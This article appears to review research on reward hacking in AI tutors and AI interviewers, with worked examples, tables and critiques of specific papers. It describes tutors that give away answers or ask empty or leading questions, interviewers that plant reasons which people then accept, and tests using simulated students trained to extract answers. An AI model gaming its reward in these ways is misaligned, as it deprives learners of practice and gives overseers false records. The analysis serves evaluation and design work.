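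Without the minimum demand, the agent with the mixed reward and the rule on prerequisites sometimes repeated a single action for most of a session. In one run it gave 137 simple explanations in 150 steps, in another it gave 140 examples, and in a third it encouraged the learner 133 times. Like the stock openers, these actions were acceptable, and the agent had no reason to vary them.

### A penalty that adjusts itself

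*MC-CPO* (Olukola and Rahimi, 2026) builds the constraints into training. As before, the agent can't choose a concept until the learner knows its prerequisites. For the other rules, the designer sets a budget for violations, and the program subtracts a penalty from the reward. The penalty's weight rises while the agent is over budget and falls while it is under, but never below zero. Training therefore searches for a suitable weight, whereas a designer using a fixed leakage penalty has to guess how large λ must be to outweigh the gain from telling.

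Their simplest example shows why blocking bad moves after training isn't enough. An agent can choose a forbidden action worth 1 or a permitted one worth 0.6. Ordinary training leads it to choose the forbidden action 99.9 percent of the time. If a filter then blocks that action, the agent earns almost nothing, because it never learned the alternative. An agent trained with the constraint earns 0.6. Similarly, a tutor that had learned only to state answers could teach just as poorly once a filter removed them.

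Olukola and Rahimi also looked for the problem in data from real platforms by counting correct answers that came with no recorded gain in mastery. These made up 26.5 percent of 340,988 interactions on Junyi Academy, a Taiwanese learning site, and 3.1 percent of 199,605 in XES3G5M, a dataset from a Chinese maths platform. They treat both figures as evidence that reward hacking occurs in deployed systems.

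That goes too far, because a student who answers correctly without moving up a level may be practising something they already know, or may need several more correct answers before the platform registers progress. Neither figure shows that a tutor caused the pattern in pursuit of a reward. The two rates also aren't comparable. Junyi's comes from the platform's decisions to move students up or down, while mastery in the other dataset is estimated from correct answers, so a correct answer there will usually count as a gain.

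The researchers then built a simulated course from each dataset. The constrained agent raised simulated mastery gains by 18 percent on the first and 54 percent on the second, but none of its ten runs on the Junyi course met all the budgets, and only 20 percent did on the other. The unconstrained agent's results on the XES3G5M course also match those from an invented 15-concept course to every decimal place reported, so the student data may have had little influence on them. The evidence for the method comes mainly from simulations that its designers built.

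### Empty questions

A tutor rewarded for asking questions can learn to ask ones that don't help the student, just as a tutor rewarded for the student's success can learn to state the answer. Suppose the student with the jacket says $35. The tutor calls this a great insight, notes that the student mentioned taking off 30 percent, and asks what a discount means to them. It then praises the reply and asks how discounts might matter here. The tutor has asked questions and encouraged the student without revealing the answer, but the student still thinks it is $35.

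The clearest measurement of this failure comes from the tutor that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained with no reward for the solve rate. Training made it better at satisfying the judges, and it leaked answers less than any of their other tutors, but the student gained about a third less than with the untrained model.

Rewarding both the process and the result makes each shortcut less attractive. *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning based AI tutor for Socratic Interdisciplinary Instruction* (2025) rewards a move with a weighted sum of teaching quality and student outcome, but only if the move passes a validity check. PEARL scores incomplete dialogues zero for a similar purpose, so the tutor earns nothing for asking endless questions that never get the student to the answer.

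A simple combination still leaves a gap, though. Suppose the reward for the jacket dialogue is the average of the solve rate and a score of 1 for asking instead of stating:

| What the tutor does | Solve rate | Asking | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| States the answer | 0.95 | 0 | 0.475 |
| Asks empty questions | 0.25 | 1 | 0.625 |
| Guides the student | 0.50 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Asks leading questions that do all the reasoning | 0.95 | 1 | 0.975 |

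Guiding now gets a higher reward than stating the answer or asking empty questions, but leading questions get the highest, because they bring the student to $36 while looking like good teaching. Multiplying the two scores would still put leading questions first. For guiding to come first, the judge has to assess what each question leaves the student to do, rather than only whether it is a question.

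## Interviews: when the agent supplies what the user was meant to say

An interviewer asks about the other person's memories, judgements or motives, and often nobody else knows the answers. Suppose a hospital wants to know why its nurses leave, so an AI interviews each one who resigns and fills in a form with a field for the main reason. One nurse says it was just time for a change. The AI asks, "So you left because of the pay?" She says yes, and the AI records pay as her main reason.

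If the interviewer had asked what was happening when she decided to leave, she might have described a new rota that put her on nights three weeks out of four, and added that she compared salaries only after she had started looking elsewhere. The interviewer would have asked several more questions and filled in the same field.

De Lima and Yang (2026), in *YIELD*, call a program that interviews people an *information elicitation agent*. It asks questions for an outside purpose, such as a court's or a newspaper's, whereas an ordinary assistant helps users with their own tasks. They point out that at any moment an interviewer has many useful questions to choose from and no single expected answer.

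### Agreement in place of a correct answer

An interviewer can earn its reward with any answer that the interviewee will accept, right or wrong. Suppose the reward is 1 for a full field and 0 for an empty one, and pay is the main reason for 40 percent of the nurses. All of those nurses agree when the interviewer suggests pay, and so do half of the others, because they are polite, in a hurry, or think pay is close enough. The suggestion then fills the field in 70 percent of interviews, and 43 percent of those entries (30 of every 70) are wrong.

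With more training, the agent might learn a more persuasive wording, such as "Most people tell us it was the pay. Was it the same for you?" If 80 percent of the nurses with other reasons now agree, the field is filled in for 88 percent of interviews, and 55 percent of the entries are wrong. The whole increase in reward comes from false answers. The interviewer loses no reward for these wrong entries, whereas a tutor that states a wrong answer usually loses reward when the student takes the test.

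The harm also differs from tutoring, where a student who hears the right answer loses the practice. In the nurse interviews, the harm comes from wrong entries and from everything the nurses would have said if the interviewer hadn't suggested a reason. A nurse who did leave because of the pay loses very little if the interviewer mentions it first, and the hospital still gets a correct entry.

### Crediting only what the interviewee adds

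One remedy is to give no credit for anything the interviewer mentioned first. De Lima and Yang's reward for a question is:

reward = number of entities in the reply that neither speaker has mentioned before

An *entity* here is something like a name, place or date that a standard language-processing program picks out of the text. The program also lists the entities in the interviewer's questions, so the interviewer gets no points when the interviewee repeats them. The interviewer scores zero for asking "So you left because of the pay?" and hearing "yes", but about two points if the nurse answers an open question with "It started in January, when Ward 6 closed".

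This rule blocks the simplest shortcut but counts only one kind of information. "I was exhausted and nobody noticed" may be the most important sentence in the interview, but it contains no entity. In De Lima and Yang's data, the average reward was 1.6 in oral histories and 0.3 in academic interviews, which often ask for opinions. Shorter answers probably explain part of that gap. The rule can also credit an answer to a leading question. If the interviewer asks, "Was it your manager?" and the nurse replies, "Yes, Karen Holt", the new name earns a point even though the interviewer supplied the reason.

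De Lima and Yang's model couldn't exploit these weaknesses because it didn't interview anyone during training. It was trained to imitate questions people had asked in real interviews, hearings and oral histories, with more weight given to questions that brought out more new entities, either immediately or later in the conversation. De Lima and Yang acknowledge that a model could otherwise inflate the count, for example by producing a list of entities, and they rely on the real dialogues to limit this risk. Their experiments therefore don't show how the reward would work with an interviewer that could try out its own questions.

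They also found a reason to be careful with human ratings. Crowd workers read 100 interview excerpts and rated four possible next questions for each: the human interviewer's own, one from a model that was only prompted, and one from each of two models trained on the interviews. The prompted model's questions scored highest on all five qualities. For effective probing, they scored 4.17 out of 5, compared with 3.71 for the human interviewers' and 3.45 for those from the model trained with the reward.

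De Lima and Yang describe the prompted questions as more verbose, leading and polished than real ones. They measured length but did not count leading questions, so "leading" is their impression. If they are right, training an interviewer on such ratings would teach it to ask leading questions, much as preference training teaches chat models to answer immediately.

### A price on every question

Interviewers often work from a guide, a list of topics to cover, and follow up on whatever else comes up. Anugraha, Padmakumar and Yang (2026), in *SparkMe*, express the aims of such an interview as a formula:

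utility = α × planned subtopics covered − β × cost of questions + γ × unplanned themes covered

In the tests, the guide had 48 subtopics. Fully covering one added 1/48 to the utility, covering an unplanned theme added 1/24, and each question after the first ten subtracted 1/72. Past the tenth question, a subtopic that takes one question therefore raises the utility by about 0.007, while one that takes two lowers it by the same amount. An unplanned theme raises the utility if it takes one or two questions and breaks even at three.

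An interviewer trained on this formula would have a strong incentive to finish each planned subtopic in one question. SparkMe checks coverage by looking for a situation, a task, an action and a result, so a bare "yes" shouldn't be enough, but the question can contain most of those elements. The interviewer might ask, "Did the pay freeze make you apply elsewhere, and are you earning more now?" The nurse replies, "Yes, the freeze was what did it. I applied in the spring and I'm better off." Her answer sounds detailed, but nearly all of it came from the question.

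SparkMe uses the formula to plan, not to train the interviewer. Every two turns, it simulates several ways the conversation could continue, including the interviewee's replies, and recommends the most promising direction. Anugraha and colleagues suggest using the formula as a training signal once simulated interviewees are more realistic.

Planning with imagined replies could lead an interviewee. In one example from Anugraha and colleagues, with a simulated lawyer, the planner imagined the lawyer using AI to "stress-test" assumptions. The interviewer then asked about AI as a kind of "stress test", and the lawyer answered, "I treat AI as a deliberate stress test for my own reasoning". The lawyer may have used the phrase earlier in the conversation. If not, the system put its own guess into the question and got it back as an answer. Their paper presents the exchange as a success because it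 opened up a theme that the guide had missed.

### How often AI interviewers lead

Anugraha and colleagues define a leading question as one that introduces new content, contains a presupposition or evaluates the interviewee's reply. They warn that such questions can influence what people report, citing research on witnesses that includes the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus's 1975 paper on leading questions and eyewitness reports.

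Their LLM judge scores each question from 1 (strongly leading) to 5 (built entirely from the interviewee's own words or universal ideas). The nurse's interviewer would probably get a 2 for suggesting the pay, or a 1 if her reply left doubt that the answer was her own. The same question can therefore score differently depending on the reply.

Anugraha and colleagues applied this judge to interviews with 70 workers about AI in their jobs. SparkMe interviewed half of the workers, and MimiTalk, an earlier AI interviewer, interviewed the rest. They merged the judge's three best scores into one, giving a scale from 1 to 3. SparkMe averaged 2.958 and MimiTalk 2.973, so at most about 4 percent of SparkMe's questions and 3 percent of MimiTalk's were even mildly leading. Only two of SparkMe's questions and three of MimiTalk's got the lowest score.

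Five human experts in qualitative or human-centred research were a little less impressed. They read 20 of the transcripts and rated how well the questions left the answers to the participant. SparkMe got 3.75 out of 5 and MimiTalk 4.20, a difference that could be due to chance. On the experts' scale, a 3 means occasional mildly leading wording and a 4 means such wording is rare. Some experts found SparkMe's questions wordy, multi-part or heavily framed, although they rated SparkMe clearly higher for following up on what participants said. An interviewer that asks for more detail may have more opportunities to suggest details to the participant.

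Both interviewers followed prompts and had no training on interview outcomes, so these low figures are a baseline. Even a few percent could be enough for training to reinforce. If each question independently has a 4 percent chance of being leading, about four in five 40-question interviews will contain at least one leading question.

In *InterviewPlayground*, Ivey, Liang and colleagues (2026) similarly define a leading question as one that suggests a desired answer, contains an assumption or otherwise steers the participant. Their judge marks each interviewer turn as leading or not, and it agreed with the median expert about as well as the experts agreed with each other (0.70 and 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement). They don't treat every leading question as a fault, since some interview styles use them deliberately.

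One study tested five AI interviewers on three topics, first with simulated participants and then with 450 people. The average numbers of leading questions in the two settings had a correlation of 0.98. The interviewers that led the simulated participants most also led people most, so a designer can use the simulation to compare interviewers. The correlation doesn't show that leading questions were equally frequent in both settings, or whether any of them changed an answer.

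The simulation could help with that last problem. Each simulated participant has a bank of 200 memories, and those with poor memory have instructions to accept a detail that a question presupposes, often without checking it. Since the researchers know what each bank contains, they could count the false details a participant accepts, but none of their 12 measures does this.

People may also object less openly than simulated participants do. When Ivey and colleagues read the transcripts with the lowest comfort ratings, they found that simulated participants tended to object directly to uncomfortable questions, while people often kept quiet and reported the questions afterwards. An interviewer trained on simulated participants might therefore wrongly treat silence as consent. People could be just as quiet when the interviewer suggests something slightly wrong.

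### Change talk that follows advice

*Motivational interviewing* is a style of counselling that helps people find their own reasons to change a habit, such as smoking or overeating. The counsellor tries to bring out *change talk*, anything the client says in favour of changing, such as "I'd like to be able to run around with my kids." Counting change talk would be an obvious way to reward an AI counsellor, but a client can also produce change talk by accepting advice. If the counsellor suggests replacing soft drinks with water, the reply "Yes, I could do that" adds to the count.

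*Schema-Guided Response Generation using Multi-Frame Dialogue State for Motivational Interviewing Systems* (Zeng and Nakano, 2025) measured how often this happened. Crowd workers talked to one of three AI counsellors, all running on GPT-4o, about either their diet or any habit they wanted to change. One counsellor, MI-FS, had examples of real sessions in its prompt. Another, DIIR, followed written strategies derived from recorded sessions. The paper's own system, SGR-MI, kept a structured record of the client's goals, problems, experiences and plans, and used it to choose what to ask about next.

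The last column below multiplies the number of statements by the share that did not follow advice.

| Topic and counsellor | Change talk per session | Share triggered by advice | Change talk without advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diet, MI-FS | 1.96 | 78.7% | 0.42 |
| Diet, DIIR | 2.42 | 25.9% | 1.79 |
| Diet, SGR-MI | 3.96 | 3.2% | 3.83 |
| Any habit, MI-FS | 3.88 | 82.8% | 0.67 |
| Any habit, DIIR | 1.96 | 44.7% | 1.08 |
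| Any habit, SGR-MI | 3.88 | 1.1% | 3.84 |

In recordings of human counsellors, advice triggered only 1.3 percent of the change talk about diet and 1.2 percent in sessions on other habits. Those clients produced far more change talk, over 20 statements per session, but they were speaking rather than typing.

When clients could discuss any habit, MI-FS and SGR-MI both averaged 3.88 change talk statements per session. A reward that counted change talk would have scored them equally, although SGR-MI's clients produced nearly six times as much of it without advice. An agent trained on that reward would have had no reason to stop advising, and a small penalty for long sessions might have been enough to make advice the better strategy. When the sessions were about diet, the same reward would have scored SGR-MI higher.

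User ratings would have favoured the adviser directly, since participants reported feeling most motivated after talking to MI-FS. Zeng and Nakano interpret this as over-reliance on AI and cite earlier research in which people disliked systems that made them think for themselves. That may be right, but good advice can also motivate people. The study covered a single session and did not check whether anyone changed their diet afterwards, so it can't show which group of clients was better off.

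Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026), in *MIThinker*, reward the counsellor's reasoning instead of the client's response. MIThinker is a small model that writes private notes before each reply. The notes assess the client's beliefs, desires, intentions, emotions and trust, and choose a counselling strategy. A larger model then writes the reply. The reward for the notes is:

reward = format + match + reasonableness

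The format score is 1 if the notes contain all the required parts and 0 otherwise. The match score is the share of the six items (the five assessments and the strategy) that agree with the reference notes. The reasonableness score, between 0 and 1, comes from a separate model trained on human preferences. Notes that have the right format, agree with the reference notes on four of the six items, and get 0.7 for reasonableness earn 1 + 0.67 + 0.7, or 2.37.

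This reward doesn't depend on what the client says next, so MIThinker can't raise it by getting the client to agree with a suggested motive. The difficulty is instead getting accurate reference notes. Counsellors don't write down their thoughts, so Yang and colleagues had a language model reconstruct them from what each counsellor said next. When experts checked the five assessments in a sample of these notes, accuracy ranged from 0.71 to 0.79, where 1 means that the experts found every one accurate.

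With GPT-4o writing the replies, the finished counsellor evoked motivation to change in 46.8 percent of sessions with simulated clients, compared with 31.5 percent for GPT-4o with a basic prompt. This success rate doesn't distinguish motives clients raised themselves from motives they accepted from the counsellor. Adding Zeng and Nakano's count would be useful.

Motivational interviewing also complicates the definition of a leading question. Its practitioners value *complex reflections*, in which the counsellor adds meaning to what the client said. If a client mentions smoking only on the balcony, the counsellor might say, "You don't want your children to see it." By Anugraha and colleagues' definition, this is at least mildly leading because it introduces new content. Yet by the standards Yang and colleagues use, more than half of an expert's reflections are complex. The practice is easier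 to defend if the client feels free to answer, "No, it's the smell", and the counsellor follows the client's version. A reward based on client agreement would count that exchange as a failure.

### Answering a vague request without asking

An assistant can supply the user's side of a conversation without asking anything. If someone writes "recommend a laptop", the assistant can guess their budget and what they need the laptop for, then recommend one straight away.

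In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) examined 5,000 queries to a commercial assistant and found that more than half lacked critical information. To test how models respond, they removed parts of complete queries. For example, a request to summarise an article in five bullet points about its economic implications became "Help me work on this article". Because they knew what they had removed, they could measure how much of it a model recovered.

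Seven language models asked a question in fewer than 11 percent of these cases. GPT-5.4 had the highest rate, 10.8 percent when both the goal and the details were missing, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had the lowest, 1.2 percent. Model size made no consistent difference, which suggests that training led the models to answer instead of asking. Newer versions have since replaced several of these models, so current rates may differ.

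Zhang and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-27B to ask for missing details. A simulated user has the complete request and reveals a missing detail only if the model asks about it. At each point in a conversation, the program compares several possible questions. It credits each question for the details it recovers immediately, up to a limit, and for how well the conversation tends to end after it, then subtracts a small penalty for every turn. A question that recovers nothing gets the average value of the alternatives' later results, minus the penalty for a turn.

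The score for the ending compares the final answer with the complete request. It falls if the answer misses something the user wanted or adds an assumption the user never made. A model that guesses a budget of $2,000 for a student with $600 therefore loses reward. This is largely a reward for the outcome, but it doesn't encourage the model to supply the user's side, because the program has a key that contains the user's actual needs.

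The table shows how often each version of the model asked a question.

| Version | Goal unclear | Goal and details missing | Complete query |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 1.6% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Prompt to ask questions | 38.4% | 47.2% | 42.8% |
| Fine-tuning on the best dialogues | 82.0% | 85.6% | 6.4% |
| Training with the reward | 88.4% | 91.2% | 5.2% |

The prompt made the model ask more often, but it asked nearly as often when it already had everything it needed as when it didn't. Training taught it to distinguish the two cases. Most of the improvement came from imitating good dialogues, and comparing questions by their reward added about six percentage points. The habit of asking carried over only partly to other material. On AmbigQA, a separate collection of ambiguous factual questions, the trained model asked in 16.3 percent of cases, up from 1.1 percent.

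Both parts of the reward contributed. When Zhang and colleagues removed the reward for how the conversation ended, the model still recovered nearly as many details per question, but its final answers matched the users' requests less well. It had learned to collect details without focusing enough on the ones that mattered.

### Information gain and how to game it

Zhang and colleagues use the term *information gain* for the details that a question recovers. In information theory, the term means how much an answer reduces uncertainty. If an interviewer thinks a nurse left for one of four equally likely reasons, its uncertainty is 2 *bits*, because two well-chosen yes-or-no questions would identify the reason. An answer that rules out two reasons leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, so its information gain is 1 bit.

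This reward seems natural for an interviewer because it favours questions with informative answers, but uncertainty can also fall when the answer is false. If the nurse falsely says yes when asked whether the reason was pay, and the interviewer believes her completely, the gain is 2 bits, the largest possible. If she answers an open question honestly, saying that it was partly the nights and partly her manager and that she can't say which mattered more, the gain is only 1 bit. A reward computed from the interviewer's own beliefs would favour the false answer because it leaves the interviewer more certain.

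Counting recovered details against a key avoids this problem. Zhang and colleagues also made their simulated user give uninformative replies to irrelevant or repeated questions, so a model can't earn reward just by continuing to ask, the way some tutors did.

A very broad question, such as "Could you tell me everything about what you need?", is harder to deal with because it relates to every missing detail at once. The simulated user is supposed to reveal only details that match the question, and the limit on immediate credit reduces the benefit of getting several at once. But whether the question works depends on how strictly the simulation matches questions to details. A person who wrote "recommend a laptop" might not know how to answer it.

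The simulated user also makes leading questions harmless. If the model asks, "Is your budget under $800?", the user reveals the real figure from the complete request because the question is about the budget. The user has no tendency to agree with a wrong guess, so a model trained with it can't learn that suggestions distort people's answers. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation. Real preferences may emerge or change during a conversation, while those in their test are fixed from the start. A shopper with no budget in mind may adopt $800 because the assistant mentioned it, in which case there was no correct figure to recover.

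### Demonstrated for tutors, inferred for interviewers

None of these papers reports an interviewer that learned to lead or dictate because its reward depended only on the outcome. De Lima and Yang's model learned from recorded questions. SparkMe and the AI counsellors in Zeng and Nakano's study followed prompts, and MIThinker's reward did not depend on the client's response. Zhang and colleagues did reward results, but they checked them against an answer key.

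The tutoring failure has been demonstrated, at least with simulated students, but the interviewing failure is inferred from the same reasoning about incentives and from signs that people accept what an agent offers them. Clients turned an AI counsellor's advice into change talk, and crowd workers preferred the wordier questions that De Lima and Yang considered leading.

There are also reasons for doubt. Interviewees know their own lives and can contradict a wrong suggestion, whereas a student who is stuck has little basis to dispute one. Interviewees also don't always give in under pressure. One participant in Ivey and colleagues' study told an interviewer that it had asked the same question six times and the answer was still no. And a judge that requires detail in the interviewee's own words would not reward the agent for a bare "yes".

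InterviewPlayground has most of what a direct test would need. Researchers could train one interviewer with a reward for covering as many topics as possible, and another with a reward only for what the participant introduced. They could then count each interviewer's leading questions and check the participants' answers against the participants' memory banks. A follow-up with people would need a subject that has records, such as the shifts a nurse worked in the months before resigning.

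## How to detect an agent that supplies answers

Detecting an interviewer's false entries requires records to check them against. A tutor should be easier to test, because the problem has a known answer and the whole conversation is on file. But published leakage rates for TutorRL-7B, the tutor that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues released, range from 17 to 83 percent. Researchers tested a tutor with the same name, but they counted different things as leakage and used different students.

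### Searching for the answer

The easiest measure to run is a program that searches the tutor's messages for the answer. It needs no judge and gives the same result every time. For the jacket, it would look for 36. It would catch a tutor that writes "the jacket costs $36", but not one that writes "thirty-six dollars" or "take $4 off $40". It would also wrongly flag a tutor for repeating the 36 that the student had just worked out, unless it recorded who wrote the number first.

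Many evaluations use a similar search to decide whether the student succeeded, and the details of the scoring greatly affect the result. *MisconceptDialogue* (2026) scored the same 2,250 tutoring dialogues by strict matching, by extracting numbers from the text, and with an LLM judge calibrated against human judgments. Measured success ranged from 42.1 to 81.3 percent depending on the method.

In *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks*, Zhao, Knežević and Käser (2026) used a program to flag any message containing the digits of the answer, then had an LLM judge decide whether the flagged message gave the answer away. The judge removes many false alarms, but it never reads messages the program didn't flag, so a tutor that does everything except the final subtraction passes. In their tests, GPT-5 was much better than the smaller models at withholding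 the answer, but some of its hints were too transparent.

### Errors in a judged leakage rate

A judge that reads the whole dialogue can catch such hints, but people disagree about them. Zhao and colleagues' judge agreed closely with two human annotators, scoring 0.81 out of 1 for tutor messages. Kadir's three raters, who also had to consider hints that narrowed the search too much, reached only 0.24 to 0.63. Raters can agree much more easily that a tutor stated the answer than that it left only a trivial step. Zhao and colleagues' figure may also slightly overstate agreement, since it comes from 30 examples and they had revised the judge's instructions until agreement was high.

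A judge's errors distort the results most when telling is rare. If *p* is the true share of dialogues in which the tutor tells, and *c* and *w* are again the shares of telling and guiding dialogues that the judge rejects, then:

measured rate = cp + w(1 − p)

Suppose *c* is 0.8 and *w* is 0.1. A tutor that tells in 40 percent of dialogues gets a measured rate of 38 percent, which is close enough. A tutor that tells in 5 percent gets 13.5 percent, and about 70 percent of its rejected dialogues are false alarms. If people label a sample of dialogues by hand, researchers can estimate *c* and *w* and correct the rate:

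p = (measured rate − w) / (c − w)

Here that gives 0.035 / 0.7, or 5 percent. The correction works only if the sample comes from the tutor under test, because a trained tutor may have learned ways of supplying the answer that the judge misses.

### One tutor, several leakage rates

Researchers have tested TutorRL and the model it started from in several ways, with these shares of dialogues containing leakage:

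| Evaluation | Untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Trained tutor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues | 29.3% | 5.4–25.1%, for λ above zero |
| Macina and colleagues | 93% | 83% |
| Zhao and colleagues, milder student | 14% | 17% |
| Zhao and colleagues, insistent student | 82% | 83% |

A weak or missing penalty in training can't be the main reason TutorRL-7B leaked more often in the tests by Macina and colleagues, because the untrained model, which has no λ, also leaked more, with its rate rising from 29.3 to 93 percent. Chance can't explain that rise either, since the 95 percent confidence interval for the 93 percent runs from 90.7 to 95.1. Macina and colleagues may still have tested a version trained with a weak penalty or none. They don't state the λ of the model they call TutorRL-7B, and the tutor trained with λ = 0 had leaked in 89.5 percent of dialogues in the original tests.

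The two evaluations differed in at least these ways:

| | Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues | Macina and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge | Gemma3-27B | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Main grounds for rejection | The full answer at the start, or the key steps without real participation | The answer before the student writes it, the method before any attempt, or a path that leaves only arithmetic |
| Tutor's instructions | Don't reveal the answer | Also don't name the method before an attempt, and leave the decisions to the student |
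| How the dialogue opens | With the student's attempt, or the tutor's request for one | With the student's first thoughts or questions |
| Longest dialogue | 16 messages | 21 messages |
| Problems | 500 | 494, apparently from the same 500 |

If the problems are nearly the same, they can explain very little of the difference in leakage. The length of the dialogues cannot explain much either. If the untrained model were equally likely to leak in each of its turns, and every dialogue ran to the limit, a rate of 29.3 percent over 8 tutor turns would rise to about 38 percent over 11. The newer instructions were stricter, so they should have reduced leakage if a model of this size could follow them.

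The most likely remaining causes are the judge and its rule, perhaps together with the opening. A student who begins with a question hasn't made an attempt yet, so a tutor that replies by naming the method breaks the newer rule in its first message, but not the older one. Having both models judge the same saved dialogues under both rules would separate the judge's effect from the rule's.

The choice of evaluation affects whether the training seems to have worked. In the original tests, training with a penalty of λ = 0.75 cut leakage by nearly two-thirds compared with the untrained model. Macina and colleagues measured a reduction of about a tenth for the released tutor, and Zhao and colleagues found none. The original comparison between tutors trained with and without a penalty is still valid, because the same judge scored them all. But the tutor learned to satisfy one rule, and most of the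 improvement didn't carry over to a stricter rule or a different student.

### Students who press for the answer

Most evaluations use a student who wants to learn. Zhao and colleagues instead gave their simulated students the goal of getting the answer out of the tutor. They put the correct solution to each of 240 grade-school word problems in the tutors' instructions and told the tutors not to reveal it.

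The least insistent student was a small language model that had only been told to seek the answer. It still mostly cooperated, and often solved the problem by following the tutor's hints. The most insistent student was the same model after it had been trained to keep pressing for the answer. The researchers separately counted the dialogues in which the tutor gave the answer and those in which the student reached it.

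| Tutor | Milder student: tutor gave it | Milder student: student reached it | Insistent student: tutor gave it | Insistent student: student reached it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10% | 64% | 34% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4% | 75% | 70% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14% | 61% | 82% | 2% |
| TutorRL-7B | 17% | 66% | 83% | 2% |

Without separate counts for answers the student worked out and answers the tutor supplied, TutorRL's results with the two students would look nearly the same. The answer appeared in about 83 percent of dialogues with the milder student and 85 percent with the insistent one. The milder student had usually worked it out, while the tutor had nearly always supplied it to the insistent one.

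The count also helps interpret the low rates. A dialogue ended once either side had given the answer, so a student who solved the problem quickly left the tutor little time to give it away. The milder student did not give the answer first in about 34 percent of its dialogues with TutorRL, and the tutor gave it in half of those. The corresponding share for Qwen2.5-32B is 16 percent. These dialogues probably involved harder problems, so neither share applies to problems in general, but the overall rate of 17 percent clearly understates how readily TutorRL gives the answer to a student who is stuck.

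A third use is to check whether a safeguard has made the tutor useless. Zhao and colleagues tried having the tutor reason about its reply before writing it, and having other models check the reply and rewrite it if it leaked. With the insistent student, these safeguards cut Qwen2.5-32B's leakage from 70 percent to 3 and 4 percent. Qwen2.5-7B's leakage fell less, from 82 percent to 38 and 61 percent. With the milder student, the 32B tutor's students reached the answer in 73 and 76 percent of dialogues, compared with 75 percent without the safeguards. A tutor that refused to discuss the problem would also have leaked very little, but its students would have solved far fewer problems.

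The insistent student is a worst case, since few pupils have been trained to extract answers. But ordinary pupils also ask for the answer, and this was the most common message Turkish pupils sent to GPT Base.

### What the student can do next

These measures all examine what someone wrote during the conversation. An evaluator can also stop the tutor and see whether the student can take the next step alone. In the jacket dialogue, the evaluator could pause once the student has $40 and ask what to do next and why. A student who understands will say that the 10 percent comes off the $40, while one who has only been answering easy questions may take it off the $50.

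A simulated student can repeat this test many times from the same point, but the results separate tutors poorly. On Macina and colleagues' new-problem test, even TutorRL and its starting model raised the student's score by 0.13 and 0.14, not far below the competent tutors' 0.19 to 0.29. The researchers therefore consider this gain a weak measure for ranking tutors, even though they train on it.

In *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors*, Neagu, Wong and colleagues examined 9,490 chats from benchmarks and from tutors in real use. Real students took up scaffolding much less than the benchmarks assume, and often ignored the tutor's approach to pursue their own goals. They argue that this isn't necessarily bad for learning. It does make the measure harder to interpret, since a student may skip a step because the tutor has already done it or because the student wanted something else. Tests that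 use a simulated student who answers every question would miss the second possibility.

The amount of help in a transcript may also be a weak predictor of later results. Lee and Park (2026), in *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions*, rated 14,637 chatbot replies to 203 students in a university AI course on a five-level scale of directness. The ratings were related to what students did next in the conversation, but they added little to predictions of students' scores on three exams once the researchers accounted for earlier achievement and behaviour in the dialogues.

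More than 95 percent of the replies gave explanations or solutions, which suggests that in ordinary use a tutor without special safeguards will mostly give direct help. The study doesn't show that telling is harmless, because there was hardly any guiding to compare it with and students weren't randomly assigned to different levels of help.

### Scoring a single reply

*MathTutorBench* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for comparing tutors quickly without recruiting students. It tests whether a model can solve problems, find mistakes in a student's work, and write a good next message in a recorded lesson. A small language model with 1.5 billion parameters scores the message.

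The researchers trained this scorer on about 8,100 pairs of replies. In some pairs, the preferred reply was a teacher's probing or focusing question and the rejected one was the written solution. In the others, the preferred reply met more of eight criteria, including not revealing the answer. In its simplest form, training minimises:

loss = −log σ(score of preferred reply − score of rejected reply)

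The function σ turns the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. If the preferred reply scores 2 and the other 0.5, the loss is about 0.20. If the scores are reversed, the loss is about 1.70, so training raises the preferred reply's score and lowers the other's.

The test used 482 replies by novice teachers and an expert's revision of each. The novices tended to correct mistakes by giving the right answer, while the experts used hints and questions. The scorer rated the expert's version higher 84 percent of the time.

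The same test suggests that a general measure of helpfulness does not reliably separate guiding from answering. Reward models trained on ordinary chat preferences chose the expert's reply only slightly more often than chance, apparently because they learned to favor direct answers from raters who like them. Language models given detailed instructions on good teaching chose the expert's reply less than 70 percent of the time.

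A specialised scorer still can't replace a leakage rate. In Macina, Kapur and Sachan's tests, the untrained Qwen3-14B gave away the solution in 98 percent of its own dialogues, yet the scorer rated its reply above the human teacher's 70 percent of the time. After training, the leakage rate fell to 32 percent, the largest improvement in the study, but the share of replies rated above the teacher's rose by only one percentage point.

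This is partly because the benchmark tests a single reply in the middle of a lesson run by a human teacher. A tutor may write a good question there and still give away the solution when it runs the lesson itself. Leading questions are probably another weakness, since so many of the preferred replies in training were questions. Macina, Daheim and colleagues warn that models could learn to exploit the scorer. They intend it to help choose which tutors to test with people, not to replace those tests.

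In *Beyond Helpfulness*, Yao, Zheng and Li propose using the gap between a model's solving and teaching scores on MathTutorBench. In the benchmark's original results, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 88 percent of the problems, but its teaching replies scored higher than the human teacher's only 6 percent of the time. A gap that wide is a good warning that a model answers instead of teaching. A narrow gap is less informative, because a model that is equally bad at both has no gap.

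Scale Labs' *TutorBench* uses a separate checklist for each of its 1,490 examples. A reply loses 5 points for giving away the answer when the student wanted only a hint, and gains 5 for each highly desirable behaviour. The benchmark's judge agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other (0.78 and 0.75). But a reply that shows three of these behaviours and gives away the answer still gets 10 of a possible 15 points. The overall score can therefore hide leakage, which reporting that item separately would reveal.

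### Whether the student needed help

All of these measures penalize giving away the answer, and most would give a high score to a tutor that never helps. TutorMoments is instead based on what the student needed at a particular moment. In *When Help is Unhelpful*, Zhang, Ross and colleagues built it from 462 transcripts of online tutoring with American children in grades 2 to 7. Experienced mathematics teachers picked out moments when the tutor should have made the work more accessible or asked for harder thinking.

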